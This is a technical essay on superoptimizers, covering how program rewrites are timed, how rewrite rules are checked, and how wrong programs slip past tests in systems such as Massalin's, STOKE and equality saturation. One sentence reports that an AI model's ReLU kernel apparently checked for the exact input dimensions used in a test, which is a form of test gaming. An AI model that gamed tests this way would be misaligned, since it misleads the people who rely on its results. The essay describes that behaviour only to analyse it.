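Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues changed two things that should have no effect on speed. One was the order in which the linker joins a program's files, which moves the code in memory. The other was the total size of the environment variables, the settings that Unix passes to each program, which moves the stack. Either change can alter which code or data compete for the same place in a cache. The effect was large enough to change whether gcc's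 `-O3` setting appeared to make a program faster than `-O2`. It occurred on both real processors they tried and on a simulated one, with both compilers, and in most of the C programs in a standard benchmark suite. None of the 133 research papers they surveyed had dealt with it adequately.

This bias is hard for a superoptimizer to avoid, because a shorter rewrite moves all the code after it. A measured gain of a few percent may come from the move and disappear when someone changes another part of the program. Curtsinger and Berger (2013) built Stabilizer to separate the effect of a code change from the effect of memory layout. It repeatedly moves a program's functions, stack and heap data to random positions while the program runs, so each run averages over many layouts. The running times then roughly follow a normal distribution, which allows standard statistical tests. Stabilizer slowed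 programs by a median of less than 7%. They used it to test LLVM's optimizations and found that `-O2` gave a significant improvement over `-O1`, but they couldn't distinguish the effect of `-O3` over `-O2` from random noise.

### Simulation as a repeatable middle way

Shypula and colleagues needed reliable running times to build PIE, a dataset for teaching language models to speed up programs. Each entry pairs two C++ programs that the same person submitted to a programming contest, with the later one at least 10% faster. On real hardware, timing noise would have made many pairs look like improvements when they were not. They therefore ran the programs in gem5, a detailed simulator of a whole computer, configured to resemble a Skylake machine. A deterministic program takes exactly the same simulated time on every run, and other researchers can reproduce the result without owning the processor.

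The dataset has 77,967 training pairs and required more than 42.8 million simulations, which would take a single processor about 16 months even at one second each. Shypula and colleagues also stopped any simulation after two minutes and left out tests that would often have exceeded the limit. The remaining tests (a median of 82.5 per training problem) may understate the speedup of programs that are faster only on large inputs.

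A simulator's measurements can be repeatable and still wrong. If gem5 models an instruction's timing incorrectly, the error appears in every run, and an optimizer can exploit it consistently. Simulation doesn't remove layout bias either, since Mytkowicz and colleagues also found it on a processor simulated with m5, a predecessor of gem5. A simulator reports the same time on every run for a given layout, but that layout may happen to make the program run faster.

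Repeatable timing also does not solve the correctness problem. In one experiment, Shypula and colleagues labeled each training program with a score for how close it came to the best known speed, then asked the model for programs with a top score. For CodeLlama 13B, an openly available model, the average speedup of a single attempt rose from 1.52x to 2.95x, while the share of attempts that passed the tests fell from 55% to 39%. Failed attempts counted as a speedup of 1x, so the average could rise despite the extra failures.

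Even the example that introduces PIE can overflow, as the two-operation average does. The example replaces a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula `n*(n+1)/2`. With signed 32-bit integers, the product overflows once n reaches 46,341, although the sum fits for n up to 65,535.

### Guide with a model, accept on a measurement

The evidence supports using a model to guide the search and measurements to decide what to keep. A model that is wrong by 10% can still lead a search to good candidates, as STOKE's crude sum did, but it can't reliably support a claim of a 5% speedup. The finalists should cover a wide enough range of predicted speeds to allow for the model's errors, because a program that the model wrongly rules out is never timed. The final timing should use fresh runs, several memory layouts, and preferably more than one machine (DeepMind measured AlphaDev's latency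 on 100 machines). If the gain is no larger than the variation between layouts, it is sensible to keep the target program.

Timing should also come after the correctness check, since a wrong program can be fast. The largest speedup in Kowalewski's thesis, 51%, was for a function that takes x, a, b and c and returns a if x equals c, b if x equals a, and otherwise c. Schkufza and colleagues had published a correct five-instruction rewrite of it. The four-instruction version printed in the thesis always returns c. Random 32-bit inputs would almost never expose the error, because the chance that x equals a or c is about one in two billion per test.

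## Allowing only transformations known to be safe

A search through arbitrary programs produces many incorrect ones, and a checker has to reject them all. An optimizer can avoid this by starting from the original program and applying only changes that preserve its behavior. As long as every permitted change does preserve behavior, the optimizer can reach only correct programs, so a speed reward can't favor an incorrect one.

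### Axioms and e-graphs

*Denali* (Joshi, Nelson and Randall, 2001) describes a superoptimizer of this kind for Compaq's Alpha processor. The superoptimizer works from a file of axioms, about 700 lines long in the prototype. One axiom, k × 2ⁿ = k << n, lets it replace a multiplication with a left shift.

Applying such rules one at a time creates what compiler writers call the phase-ordering problem. Each replacement discards the old expression and any improvement that would have started from it. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of (a × 2) / 2. If a compiler first turns a × 2 into the faster a << 1, it can no longer cancel the two 2s.

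Denali avoids the problem with an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes. Each operation takes whole classes as its inputs, so a small graph can represent a huge number of programs. When a rule matches an expression, it adds a new expression to the same class and deletes nothing. For (a × 2) / 2, the e-graph starts with four classes: P = {a}, Q = {2}, R = {P × Q} and S = {R / Q}, where S represents the whole expression.

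| Rule | Effect on the e-graph |
|---|---|
| x × 2 = x << 1 | Adds T = {1}; R becomes {P × Q, P << T} |
| (x × y) / z = x × (y / z) | Adds U = {Q / Q}; S becomes {R / Q, P × U} |
| x / x = 1 | Merges U with T |
| x × 1 = x | Merges S with P, so the answer's class now contains a |

After these steps, applying the rules again adds nothing new to the graph, a state known as saturation. The final step, extraction, picks the expression in the answer's class that takes the least computation, which here is a, with no operations. Introducing the shift first did not prevent this result, because a × 2 was still in the graph.

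Denali's extraction step uses a solver for true-or-false constraints. The constraints describe which instruction starts in which clock cycle, and the solver looks for a program that fits a budget of, say, eight cycles. Denali then varies the budget until it has a program that takes K cycles and a proof that K − 1 are too few. For reversing the order of four bytes, it found a five-cycle program in about 25 seconds. The proof covers only programs that the axioms can reach, and it relies on the user's estimates of how long memory reads take. But a missing axiom or a bad estimate can only make the output slower than necessary, not wrong.

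*Equality Saturation* (Tate, Stepp and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to loops with Peggy, an optimizer for Java. Peggy represents a variable that changes in a loop as the sequence of its values, so ordinary algebra applies to it. In one example, a loop uses i × 5, and i rises by 1 on each pass and sometimes by a further 3. The loop can avoid the multiplication by storing i × 5 instead of i and adding 5 and 15 instead of 1 and 3. A conventional compiler would miss this optimization if it had already replaced i × 5 with a shift and an addition. Peggy's e-graph for the example contains seven independent equalities and therefore 2⁷ = 128 versions of the program.

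Saturation can take too long or never happen. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025) lists the question of when it terminates as an open problem. Peggy reached saturation for 84% of the methods in its benchmarks and stopped at a fixed limit for the rest. Stopping early is safe because every version in the graph is equivalent to the target.

### Schedules kept apart from the algorithm

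Halide, an image-processing language that Ragan-Kelley and colleagues introduced in 2012, makes the programmer write what to compute separately from how to compute it. The first part, the algorithm, defines each pixel by a formula. A simple blur has two stages:

```
h(x, y)   = (in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)) / 3
out(x, y) = (h(x, y-1) + h(x, y) + h(x, y+1)) / 3
```

The second part, the schedule, specifies the order of the work and which results to store. One schedule computes and stores every value of h, then reads them back, which causes a lot of memory traffic. Another recomputes h each time `out` uses it, which avoids the storage but triples the arithmetic in the first stage. A third works through the image in small tiles, so that h stays in the processor's cache, and repeats work only at the edges of tiles. All three produce the same image, so a search can time thousands of schedules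 without comparing their outputs.

TVM, a compiler for machine learning released in the late 2010s, applies the same separation to neural network operations. It uses a learned model of running time to decide which schedules to try on real hardware.

A scheduler can't change the formula, so any waste in the formula remains. It could divide the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n among several processor cores, but it would never replace the loop with `n*(n+1)/2`, so it could never introduce the overflow that comes with that replacement.

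### Rules that a machine writes and a prover checks

Neural-network software represents a model as a graph of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers), and engineers have traditionally written the rules for simplifying these graphs by hand. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automates the rule-writing. It takes a list of operator specifications, generates candidate substitutions from those operators, and verifies every one with a theorem prover.

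TASO finds candidate substitutions by enumerating graphs of up to four operators and computing a fingerprint of each one's output. Graphs with matching fingerprints go on to further tests and then to the prover. Graf's seminar slides on the system, *TASO* (2022), list 743 resulting substitutions. The code for this was about 1,400 lines long, whereas TensorFlow's hand-written graph optimizations took about 53,000.

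Rechecking the rules is fast. Willsey and colleagues put both sides of each rule into an e-graph, applied TASO's trusted axioms, and checked whether the two sides ended up in the same equivalence class. This took 1.56 seconds, compared with 24.65 seconds for the SMT solver Z3, which TASO had used.

People still write the axioms, and the proofs are only as reliable as those axioms. TASO's axioms include the associativity of addition, which is true of real numbers but not of floating-point numbers, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. Herbie, a tool for making floating-point code more accurate, uses such identities because they change the rounding. Mirage later extended TASO's approach from graphs of operations to the code inside GPU kernels.

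### Learning which passes to run

A compiler optimizes a program in steps called passes, such as removing dead code or simplifying loops. A learned optimizer can choose which passes to run and in what order, while leaving the compiler to write the code. AutoPhase did this with reinforcement learning, using 56 statistics to describe each program. CompilerGym supplies compiler environments and collections of programs for such experiments.

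Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, trained language models on the same task, using AutoPhase's statistics and CompilerGym's programs. Their models choose from 124 LLVM passes and `-Oz`, LLVM's standard setting for small code. The reward is

`reward = w₁ × F + w₂ × α × (N₀ − N) / N₀`

where F is 1.5 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise, N₀ and N are the instruction counts before and after optimization, and w₁, w₂ and α are fixed weights. Nothing in this formula measures correctness. If the model wrote the code itself, an empty program would earn the maximum for the second term. Because it can only name passes, it has to earn the reward by choosing them well. The largest model produced code with 8.46% fewer instructions than `-Oz` on average, in 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner, a conventional search tool, achieved 6.09% in 200 seconds.

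These figures measure instruction count, not speed. *WarmTuner* (2026) trains a system to choose compiler flags to reduce running time, and reports the best overall results among the tuners it compared. A list of allowed flags needs vetting too. For example, gcc's `-ffast-math` makes some programs faster by allowing their floating-point results to change.

Restricting a model to choosing compiler passes keeps its coding errors out of the program. At Meta, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model to produce a list of passes and, as a secondary exercise, the optimized code itself. Running the listed passes gave 3.0% fewer instructions than the compiler's own choices. The code that the model wrote failed to compile 9% of the time and exactly matched the compiler's output 70% of the time, though code that doesn't match may still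 be correct.

### How the rules fail

One rule in the e-graph example, (x × y) / z = x × (y / z), holds for real numbers but not for machine integers. If a is the 8-bit number 200, then a × 2 wraps round from 400 to 144, so the original program, (a × 2) / 2, returns 72, while the extracted program returns 200.

A close relative of this rule would produce the faulty average. Suppose an e-graph contains

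`x + (y >> 1) = (2*x + y) >> 1`

which is true as long as nothing overflows. With x = a & b and y = a ^ b, it turns the correct four-operation average into `(2*(a & b) + (a ^ b)) >> 1`. The part inside the outer brackets equals a + b even when the sum wraps round, so a second, perfectly valid rule shortens the program to `(a + b) >> 1`. Extraction then chooses the faulty version because it is the cheapest. A few wrong rules can therefore do more harm than their number suggests.

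E-graphs also fit poorly with undefined behavior. Merging two expressions lets either replace the other, whereas refinement allows replacement in only one direction. If a program computes both `a + b > a` and `b > 0` for signed numbers and an e-graph merges them, extraction may reuse the first result in place of the second, which is wrong when the addition overflows.

Experts sometimes write incorrect rules. In 2015, Lopes, Regehr and two colleagues introduced Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, to check the peephole optimizations in LLVM, a production compiler. These optimizations replace short patterns of instructions with more efficient ones. The team translated more than 300 of them into a small language, and Alive used an SMT solver to search for inputs on which each one broke refinement. It found that eight were wrong.

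A correct rule must also be implemented correctly. Csmith, which Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah described in 2011, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

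CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof of correctness, did much better. Csmith found some faults in parts that the proof didn't cover. After these were fixed, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no further cases of wrong code. Testing can't show that none remain, but CompCert had none of the optimization bugs that Csmith found in the other compilers.

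Combining passes in unusual orders exposes still more faults. In *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) selected 167 of LLVM's 346 pass options, leaving out those that can change a program's meaning. To prepare training data, they tried thousands of random lists of these passes on each program and kept the list that gave the smallest binary. They then applied the lists they had kept to 164 small C++ programs with built-in tests. Of 1,704,443 distinct lists, 167,971 (9.85%) made the compiler fail or the tests crash.

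That share includes compiler crashes, which can't mislead anyone, as well as wrong code. Selecting lists that produce small binaries may also have raised it, since wrongly deleting code makes a binary smaller. But 164 small programs can't expose every fault, so some of the lists that passed may still miscompile other code. Cummins and colleagues discarded the failing lists before training. The search had reduced code size by 7.1% relative to `-Oz`, and the finished model achieved 77% of that reduction without compiling each new program thousands of times.

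An optimizer built on safe rules can therefore still benefit from a check on its output, and the rules themselves can provide that check. Tate and colleagues used Peggy to test Soot, an existing Java optimizer, by putting the original and optimized versions of programs into the same e-graph and checking whether they became equal. Peggy validated 98% of the runs, and the remainder led to the discovery of a bug in Soot.

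### Can safe steps reach the best program?

Schkufza and colleagues built STOKE partly because they thought rule-based methods would miss the best code. Their main example is Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in RSA encryption. gcc's version builds a 128-bit product from four multiplications, while STOKE's computes the whole product with one instruction. They argue that no sequence of short local replacements leads from one version to the other. Their objection to Denali and equality saturation is that an expert might not think to write the necessary axiom, and that no set of expert rules is likely to cover every interesting optimization. They present this second objection as a doubt and don't report a measured failure.

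The first objection is convincing for an optimizer that looks at a few instructions at a time and keeps only improvements, but it doesn't rule out longer chains of equal programs. Any two equivalent pieces of loop-free code on fixed-width words can be expanded into single-bit operations, and the laws of Boolean algebra are enough to turn one expansion into the other. However, the expressions along the way can be very large. Denali already finds more than a hundred ways to compute a + b + c + d + e, and gcc's 27-instruction routine also has carries to track. An e-graph could run out of time or memory long before it connected the two versions.

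Tate and colleagues partly answer the second objection by showing that simple axioms can combine into optimizations nobody planned. One of their programs has two nested loops and computes i × 10 + j, with j counting from 0 to 9. Peggy replaced the calculation with a running total that rises by 1 each time. To do this, it had to treat the constant 10 as the result of a loop that counts to 10, a step that looks absurd on its own. The researchers hadn't realized that their axioms allowed this.

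*Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization* (2021) points out that e-graphs can also reach programs that ordinary rewriting with the same rules cannot. Suppose one rule turns a into b, another turns a into c, and a program contains both a and f(b). The e-graph puts b and c in the same class, so it can replace f(b) with f(c), although no rule turns b into c.

Even so, an e-graph can't use an instruction that no axiom mentions. Denali could use the Alpha's `s4addl`, which multiplies by four and adds, only because its axiom file defined it. Someone would have to define x86's wide multiplication in the same way. Writing that definition takes less foresight than predicting the whole optimization, because it's in the processor's manual. But the search would still have to find that gcc's four multiplications compute one product.

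Machine-generated rules don't depend on an expert thinking of them, but enumerating them takes so much computation that they have to be short. TASO's rules have at most four operators, and those in Bansal and Aiken's x86 system replace at most six instructions with at most three. Both limits are far too small for a 27-instruction routine. STOKE can rewrite one that long because its search may pass through incorrect programs, but unlike Peggy, it can't handle loops.

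The two approaches can also be combined. Bansal and Aiken's system stores the replacements it has verified in a database, where the optimizer can look them up as rules. The slow search then has to find and prove each replacement only once.

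## Testing candidates first and proving the survivors

To fill such a database, an optimizer must search through arbitrary programs, nearly all of which are wrong. Trying to prove every one correct would take too long, but most wrong programs give a wrong answer on the first or second input. Superoptimizers therefore test every candidate on a few inputs and attempt a proof only for those that pass. Massalin planned to do this in 1987 but ended up relying on tests alone. Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* added an automatic proof after the tests in 2006, and STOKE did the same for much longer programs in 2013.

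| | Massalin | Bansal and Aiken | STOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Every program, shortest first | Every program of up to 3 instructions | Random changes to a program of up to 50 instructions |
| Tests per candidate | A few hand-picked inputs, then a larger batch | 2, then 18 | 32 |
| Candidates per second | 50,000 | 500,000 | Over 50,000 at its peak |
| Final check | A person reads the program | SAT solver | SMT solver |

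### Why Massalin dropped the proof

Massalin's superoptimizer took a function written in machine code for Motorola's 68020 processor. It tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on until one matched the function. The first correct match was therefore the shortest program the superoptimizer could build from its list of instructions.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer tried to prove equivalence for every candidate. It wrote each output bit as a Boolean formula in the input bits and compared the formulas minterm by minterm. A minterm is one complete setting of the input bits that makes the output 1, and an addition can have about two billion of them. It could check only about 40 programs a second, which limited the search to programs of up to three instructions.

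The second version ran each candidate on the processor and compared its outputs with the target's. This raised the rate to 50,000 programs a second, and the search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours. Faster checking explains only part of this, since even ten instructions form a trillion sequences of length 12, which would take 231 days to test at that rate. Massalin also used a short list of instructions (10 to 15, by Bansal and Aiken's account) and skipped any program containing a sequence with a shorter equivalent. For example, copying X to Y and then Y back to X does no more than the first copy. The Boolean proof still helped find such sequences in advance. A mistake in that step could make the search miss the best program but not accept a wrong one.

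Massalin's main example is signum, a function that returns 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers. The first three test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always give the same answer or simply return their input. Candidates that passed then had to handle every whole number from −1024 to 1024. A C compiler needed nine instructions for signum, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found four:

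```
add.l  d0,d0     d0 becomes 2x
subx.l d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0        d0 becomes 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. Doubling x pushes its sign bit into the carry, so the carry is 1 if x is negative. The second instruction subtracts d1 from itself, so the old contents of d1 don't matter, and the result is −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise. The third is useful only for its effect on the carry, which it sets to 1 unless x is zero. The last instruction combines the two results:

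| x | d1 after the second instruction | Carry after the third | Final d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

Changing one instruction produces a faulty program that Massalin's tests would have missed. The 68020 also has a plain `neg` instruction, which ignores the incoming carry. If `neg` replaces `negx`, the program is still right for every number from −1024 to 1024, and for every other 32-bit number except −2,147,483,648. Doubling that number leaves 0 in d0, so `neg` produces no carry and the program returns −2. The faulty version is as short as the correct one, so a search that reached it first would have printed it and stopped.

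Massalin nevertheless reported no incorrect programs. While Massalin still used the Boolean proof, very few candidates passed the tests but failed the proof. Most interesting programs had formulas too large to fit in memory, so Massalin dropped the proof and inspected the results by hand, which was manageable for programs of 4 to 13 instructions.

The programs' small size probably explains much of this record. The four signum instructions occupy 64 bits, while an arbitrary list of 2,049 answers, each −1, 0 or 1, would take more than 3,000 bits. A program that short can't store the test answers, so it has to compute them by some rule, and a simple rule that fits all 2,049 is usually the right one. The exceptions tend to resemble the `neg` version, which follows the right rule until an unusual event such as an overflow. Longer programs don't have this protection. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, for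 instance, had room to check whether its input had the exact dimensions used in the test.

Inspecting a program by hand is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Massalin explained the correct program by saying that `negx` sets the carry exactly when d0 is nonzero. That explanation omits the incoming carry, so it would justify the faulty `neg` version equally well.

The GNU superoptimizer, which Granlund and Kenner described in 1992, also relied on exhaustive search and tests. It looked for branch-free code that the gcc compiler could use to compute a function the user chose, such as an absolute value or a maximum. Gschwind (1993), in *Superoptimizer (was Re: Folk Theorem ...)*, quoted its manual, which warns that a result may be wrong "with a very small probability" and tells users to check it. The manual's author had never found an incorrect sequence either. But at that time neither program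 automatically checked the sequences that passed its tests, so errors could have gone unnoticed.

For some functions, tests can serve as a proof. One of Massalin's programs divides a number from 0 to 99 by 10 without using a division instruction, and running it on all 100 inputs shows whether it is correct. The program also works up to 102, but at 103 an intermediate sum overflows its byte and the program returns 6 instead of 10.

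### Programs that pass the tests but fail the proof

Bansal and Aiken wanted an optimizer that could learn thousands of replacement rules, too many for a person to inspect, and apply them whenever someone compiled a program. They collected short instruction sequences from existing x86 programs and searched for faster or smaller replacements for all of them at once.

Their system runs each collected sequence from two random machine states, which set the starting contents of the registers and memory. It combines the resulting contents into a single number, called a fingerprint, and stores the sequence under that number in a table. It then runs every candidate from the same two states. If a candidate's fingerprint isn't in the table, the candidate can't replace any of the collected sequences, so the system discards it after a single lookup. This lets one search find possible replacements for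 all the collected sequences. Extra instructions confine each memory access to a 256-byte region so that candidates can't damage the optimizer's own memory.

x86 has 162.1 billion possible sequences of just three instructions under Bansal and Aiken's limits on registers and constants. Many of these differ only in the names of their registers. For example, an instruction that copies one register to another has 56 versions on a machine with eight registers. Their system tries only one version of each sequence and leaves out instructions that have a more efficient equivalent, which reduces the total to 3.11 billion. At 500,000 sequences a second, this shortens the search from almost four days to less than two hours.

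Candidates with a matching fingerprint then go through 18 tests. One sets every bit of the machine state to 0, one sets every bit to 1, and the other 16 are random. If a candidate passes, the system translates both programs into true-or-false formulas and gives them to a SAT solver, which looks for a starting state that makes the results differ.

Bansal and Aiken, unlike Massalin, found a number of pairs that passed all the tests but failed the proof. Almost all of these involved a calculation that discards information, such as a comparison. Suppose the target returns 1 if a + 1 equals b and 0 otherwise, while the candidate always returns 0. The two agree on the all-zeros test, where a + 1 is 1 and b is 0, and on the all-ones test, where a + 1 wraps round to 0 and b is the largest possible number. The chance that a + 1 equals b in any of the 16 random tests is about one in 270 million, so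 the candidate almost certainly passes. A solver would easily find a counterexample, such as a = 0 and b = 1.

Memory accesses cause a similar problem. If a program writes to one address and then reads from another, the result depends on whether the two addresses are the same. Bansal and Aiken found that random tests almost never made the addresses equal, so a rewrite that is correct only when they differ usually passes. They include in the solver's formulas the rule that equal addresses hold equal data, and they treat any two addresses as possibly equal unless they have information that the addresses differ. This can make the solver reject a correct rewrite but not accept a wrong one.

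The difference from Massalin's experience may come partly from the tests. Massalin's 2,049 consecutive numbers covered the region around zero thoroughly, whereas Bansal and Aiken had only 18 tests, most of them random. Their search also used about 300 kinds of instruction, including ones that access memory, which gave it many more ways to find a program that was almost right.

A wrong rule would also do more damage in their system than in Massalin's. On standard benchmark programs, the optimizer applied about 600 rules a total of roughly 28,600 times. By the counts in their table, eight of those rules accounted for almost two-thirds of the uses. If one of the eight had been wrong, it would have put the same fault in more than a thousand places. Optimizing a whole program took less than two seconds, too little time for anyone to inspect the changes.

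The solver relies on a description of the processor that took about two weeks to write. Bansal and Aiken ran their tests on a real Pentium, so an error in that description could lead them to accept an incorrect rewrite only if the rewrite also passed on the hardware. The tests can therefore catch some errors that the proof misses, and the proof, which covers every input, can catch incorrect rewrites that pass the tests because only a few inputs were tried.

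The system learned about 2,100 rules for speed and 3,000 for size. On six small array loops, its code ran between 1.7 and 10 times faster than gcc's, partly because it found uses for vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. For example, x86 has an instruction that adds up the absolute differences between two groups of eight bytes. The optimizer set one group to zero, so the instruction added up the other eight bytes. Whole programs ran only 1 to 5% faster than with gcc, and less than 1% faster than with Intel's compiler. The gains varied between runs, and differences that small can also come from changes in memory layout.

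Bansal and Aiken later reused the approach in *Binary Translation Using Peephole Superoptimizers*, where they used superoptimization to learn rules for translating programs from PowerPC processors to x86. On large benchmarks, the translated programs ran at a median of 67% of the speed of natively compiled ones.

### Searching through wrong programs on purpose

Exhaustive search can't reach much longer programs. With x86's nearly 400 kinds of instruction, there are about 10²⁸ sequences of length 11 even before choosing registers. Schkufza and colleagues therefore gave up on trying everything. STOKE changes a program at random and uses a cost to decide which changes to keep:

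`cost(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)`

The second term is the latency estimate for speed. The first measures how far the rewrite R is from being correct, and it is zero only for a program that matches the target. To estimate it, STOKE runs R on 32 tests and adds up three things:

- the number of wrong bits in the registers that matter
- the number of wrong bits in memory
- a penalty for errors: 1 for each access to an invalid address, 1 for each floating-point exception and 2 for each read of an undefined value

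Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to a program that is nearly right, which a yes-or-no proof can't do. But the count doesn't always reflect the size of the numerical error. The two-operation average, `(a + b) >> 1`, is 128 too low whenever the sum overflows, yet only its top bit is wrong, so each failed test adds just 1 to the count. The three-operation version, `(a >> 1) + (b >> 1)`, is never off by more than 1, but for 255 and 1 it returns 127 instead of 128, and all eight bits are wrong.

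At each step, STOKE proposes a change to the current program. About half the time it changes an operand, such as a register or a constant. Otherwise it changes the kind of instruction, swaps two instructions, or replaces an instruction with a random one or an empty slot. It accepts the new program R* in place of R according to the Metropolis rule:

`probability = min(1, exp(−β × (cost(R*) − cost(R))))`

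The preprint prints a ratio of the two costs here, but its other formulas imply a difference, which ensures that STOKE always accepts an improvement. STOKE sets β, which controls how strict the search is, to 0.1. A change that raises the cost by 1 then has a 90% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 10 has a 37% chance. This lets the search pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.

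Suppose the current program is the correct four-operation average, each operation takes one cycle, and a change would produce the faulty two-operation version. With 32 random tests, about 16 fail by one bit each, which adds about 16 to the cost. Saving two cycles subtracts 2, so the total rises by about 14, and STOKE would accept the faulty program about one time in four. The search could still return to a correct program later.

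If nearly all the tests used small numbers and only one overflowed, the faulty program's cost would go up by 1 for the wrong bit and down by 2 for speed. Its total cost would then be lower than the correct program's, even though the tests had caught the fault. STOKE avoids returning such a program because it uses the cost only to guide the search and makes its final choice among rewrites that the solver has confirmed.

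The Metropolis rule also lets STOKE stop testing a candidate early. STOKE draws its random number before running the tests, calculates the highest cost it would accept, and stops as soon as the running total exceeds that limit. On one benchmark, this nearly tripled the number of candidates it could try per second.

An early version of STOKE started from slow, unoptimized code and consistently produced code as good as gcc's best output, but rarely as good as an expert programmer's. The search made only small changes, so to reach a different algorithm it had to build the new code alongside the old, making the program slower until it could delete the old code at the end. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and looks for correct programs, ignoring speed. The optimization phase starts from the original code and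 any correct programs that synthesis found, and scores candidates on both correctness and speed.

Synthesis works best when the search can find the parts of a solution one at a time, so STOKE also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, minus a small penalty. On one benchmark, the search with this change reached a cost of zero in the time the stricter version took to do slightly better than random guessing. Because of the penalty, a program that leaves its answer in the wrong place can't reach zero.

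Partial credit can also mislead the search. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by at most 32 bits across 32 tests, while random 32-bit answers would be wrong by about 512. The zero program therefore scores close to a correct one. It could never pass the tests, but it wastes search time because it contains none of the required calculation for the search to build on. Synthesis failed on this benchmark and on two others where wrong programs also scored well. The optimization phase, which starts from the target program, still produced code comparable to that of production compilers.

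### When STOKE calls the solver

STOKE calls the solver only when a rewrite passes all 32 tests. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests. Schkufza and colleagues could run fewer than 100 proofs a second but almost 500,000 tests. At 32 tests each, that is about 15,600 candidates a second, and stopping tests early raised the peak to over 50,000. The preprint's text describes this last figure as a number of tests, but its graph shows candidates, which fits the testing speed. A later version ran between 1 and 10 million tests a second by compiling candidates to machine code instead of emulating them, but it still ran fewer than 1,000 proofs a second, so testing first still made sense.

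For Montgomery multiplication, STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and found a version with 11 instructions. This version is 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of `gcc -O3`, and slightly faster than the expert-written version in the OpenSSL encryption library. Schkufza and colleagues believe that no faster x86 program exists for this function, but a random search can't establish that. Massalin could claim to have found the shortest program because his method had tried all the shorter ones.

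A proof from STOKE's solver depends on two simplifications. One is the assumption that code refers to the stack, the area of memory where a function keeps its local variables, only by fixed distances from the stack pointer. The solver can then treat each stack location as a named variable, which makes the proof much faster because the solver doesn't have to check every pair of stack accesses for possible overlap. The assumption suits simple compiled code but fails if a program stores the address of a local variable in another register and writes through that address.

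In that case, the solver could accept a wrong program. For example, the target might store 5 in a local variable, write 7 through a pointer and then read the variable, while a rewrite skips the read and uses 5. If the pointer refers to that variable, the correct answer is 7, but a solver that treats the two locations as separate would report the programs as equivalent. The checker is therefore sound only for code that satisfies the assumption.

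STOKE's other simplification is to treat 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This was needed because the solver couldn't finish when a formula contained two or more of these operations, and some benchmarks contained four. A proof that holds for any such functions also holds for actual multiplication and division, so the simplification doesn't cause false accepts.

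Treating an operation such as multiplication as an unknown function makes the checker incomplete, meaning that it can reject correct rewrites. For example, the solver can't prove that a × b equals b × a, because an unknown function might give different results when its inputs are swapped. It may return a counterexample in which the two products differ, which can't happen on a real processor. The optimizer then misses a possible speedup, but the program stays correct.

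The rule that equal inputs give equal outputs isn't enough to prove the Montgomery rewrite, because the rewrite's single wide multiplication has different inputs from the four smaller multiplications in gcc's version. The later version of STOKE added a small set of axioms about multiplication. Such axioms let the solver prove more rewrites, but users also have to trust them, since a false axiom could lead the solver to accept an incorrect rewrite.

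Another of the preprint's results appears to be wrong as printed. The target computes a × x + y for four pairs of 32-bit integers, and STOKE's rewrite handles all four at once with the vector instructions `pmullw` and `paddw`. These instructions treat each 32-bit number as two separate 16-bit numbers. With a = 100, x = 1,000 and y = 0, the target gives 100,000, but the printed rewrite gives 34,464. Random 32-bit tests would expose this almost immediately, and x86 has similar instructions for 32-bit numbers, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the listing. The emulator and the solver may also have both modeled these instructions incorrectly. The original STOKE ran its tests in an emulator, so it lacked the protection against such errors that Bansal and Aiken got by testing on a real processor.

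Kowalewski also tested this rewrite. It had far fewer instructions than gcc's version but was no more than 3% faster, compared with about 30% in the original experiment. In another test, a program that finds the shortest route through a set of cities crashed after STOKE optimized it.

A STOKE result doesn't always come with a proof. Users can choose to check a rewrite with tests alone, with a proof that covers a limited number of cases, or with a proof that covers every input. On the project's page, the developers describe STOKE as a research prototype that isn't ready for production.

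## Turning failed proofs into new tests

STOKE adds each counterexample from its solver to its tests. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) builds the whole search around this step. A synthesizer proposes a program that passes the current tests, and a solver looks for an input that makes it fail. If the solver finds one, CEGIS adds it to the tests and the synthesizer proposes another program. If the solver proves that none exists, the program is correct and the search ends.

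### Three tests instead of sixteen

Suppose a target program uses a slow loop to compute `x & (x - 1)` on 4-bit numbers (0 to 15). This turns off the lowest 1 bit, so 12 (binary 1100) becomes 8 (1000). The synthesizer looks for a faster program, trying the shortest ones first, and starts with a single test, x = 0, where the answer is 0.

| Tests | Candidate | Inputs answered correctly, of 16 | Counterexample |
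|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `return 0` | 5 | 3, where the target gives 2 |
| 0, 3 | `x & 14` | 9 | 2, where the target gives 0 |
| 0, 3, 2 | `x & (x - 1)` | 16 | None |

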